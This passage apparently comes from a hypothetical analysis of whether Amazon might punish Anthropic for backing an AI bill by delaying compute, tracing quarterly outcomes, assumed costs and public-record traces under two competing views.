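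Suppose also that each block costs $300 million a quarter to rent. Anthropic earned $1.72 of revenue per dollar of compute in the third quarter of 2026, so at that rate the delay would cost it about $516 million in sales. Sean points out that Anthropic pays only as Amazon delivers capacity, so it would save the rent, and its net loss would be about $216 million. Through its stake, Amazon would bear at most $52 million of that loss. Amazon would also lose $300 million in rent if the machines stood idle, but with customers waiting, it could rent them to someone else. Punishing Anthropic would then cost Amazon at most $52 million.

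In the first quarter, Anthropic rents short-term compute at a premium and trims its research. If the mutual-check view is right, Anthropic keeps supporting the bill and asks Google for 100 megawatts, Google offers to deliver by the summer, and Anthropic makes sure Amazon knows about the offer. If the double-dependence view is right, Google has no capacity to spare before 2028, and Anthropic stops talking about the bill.

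If Amazon is worried about losing business, it delivers both the late block and the next one by the end of the second quarter; if it isn't, it lets the second block slip too. Anthropic tightens its usage limits, then announces that it supports the bill's aims but wants an exemption for systems already in use.

Anthropic's third-quarter orders would differ under the two views. If the mutual-check view is right, Anthropic would give Google an order that Amazon had expected to win, and Amazon would offer a right to cancel capacity that arrives late, hoping to win the next order. If the double-dependence view is right, the bill would fail in committee, the missing chips would arrive, and Anthropic would sign a larger order with Amazon on the old terms.

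A similar bill might come up in a state legislature in the fourth quarter. If having two backers protects Anthropic, it would endorse the bill and still receive its chips on time. If Anthropic is dependent on its backers, it would take no position, even without a request from Amazon.

Outsiders would see only parts of this. Federal lobbying reports, which companies file each quarter, would list the bill but generally not the side each company took. Anthropic's quarterly report in May might mention late capacity without naming Amazon. If Anthropic gave in, the public record for the year would show a construction delay, a revised position on a bill and a large new order, each of which could have an innocent explanation.

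OpenAI's experience could help identify the cause of a delay, because OpenAI has also promised to use a large amount of Trainium capacity. If OpenAI's chips at the same sites were also late, the power supply would be the more likely explanation. If only Anthropic's were late, retaliation would become more plausible, though Amazon might have prioritized OpenAI for commercial reasons.

The outcome could also depend on what the bill requires. If cloud companies had to report their customers' largest training runs, Google would probably oppose the bill too. Google could still profit by taking the order that Amazon had put at risk, but doing so would help Anthropic keep supporting a law that Google wanted to defeat.
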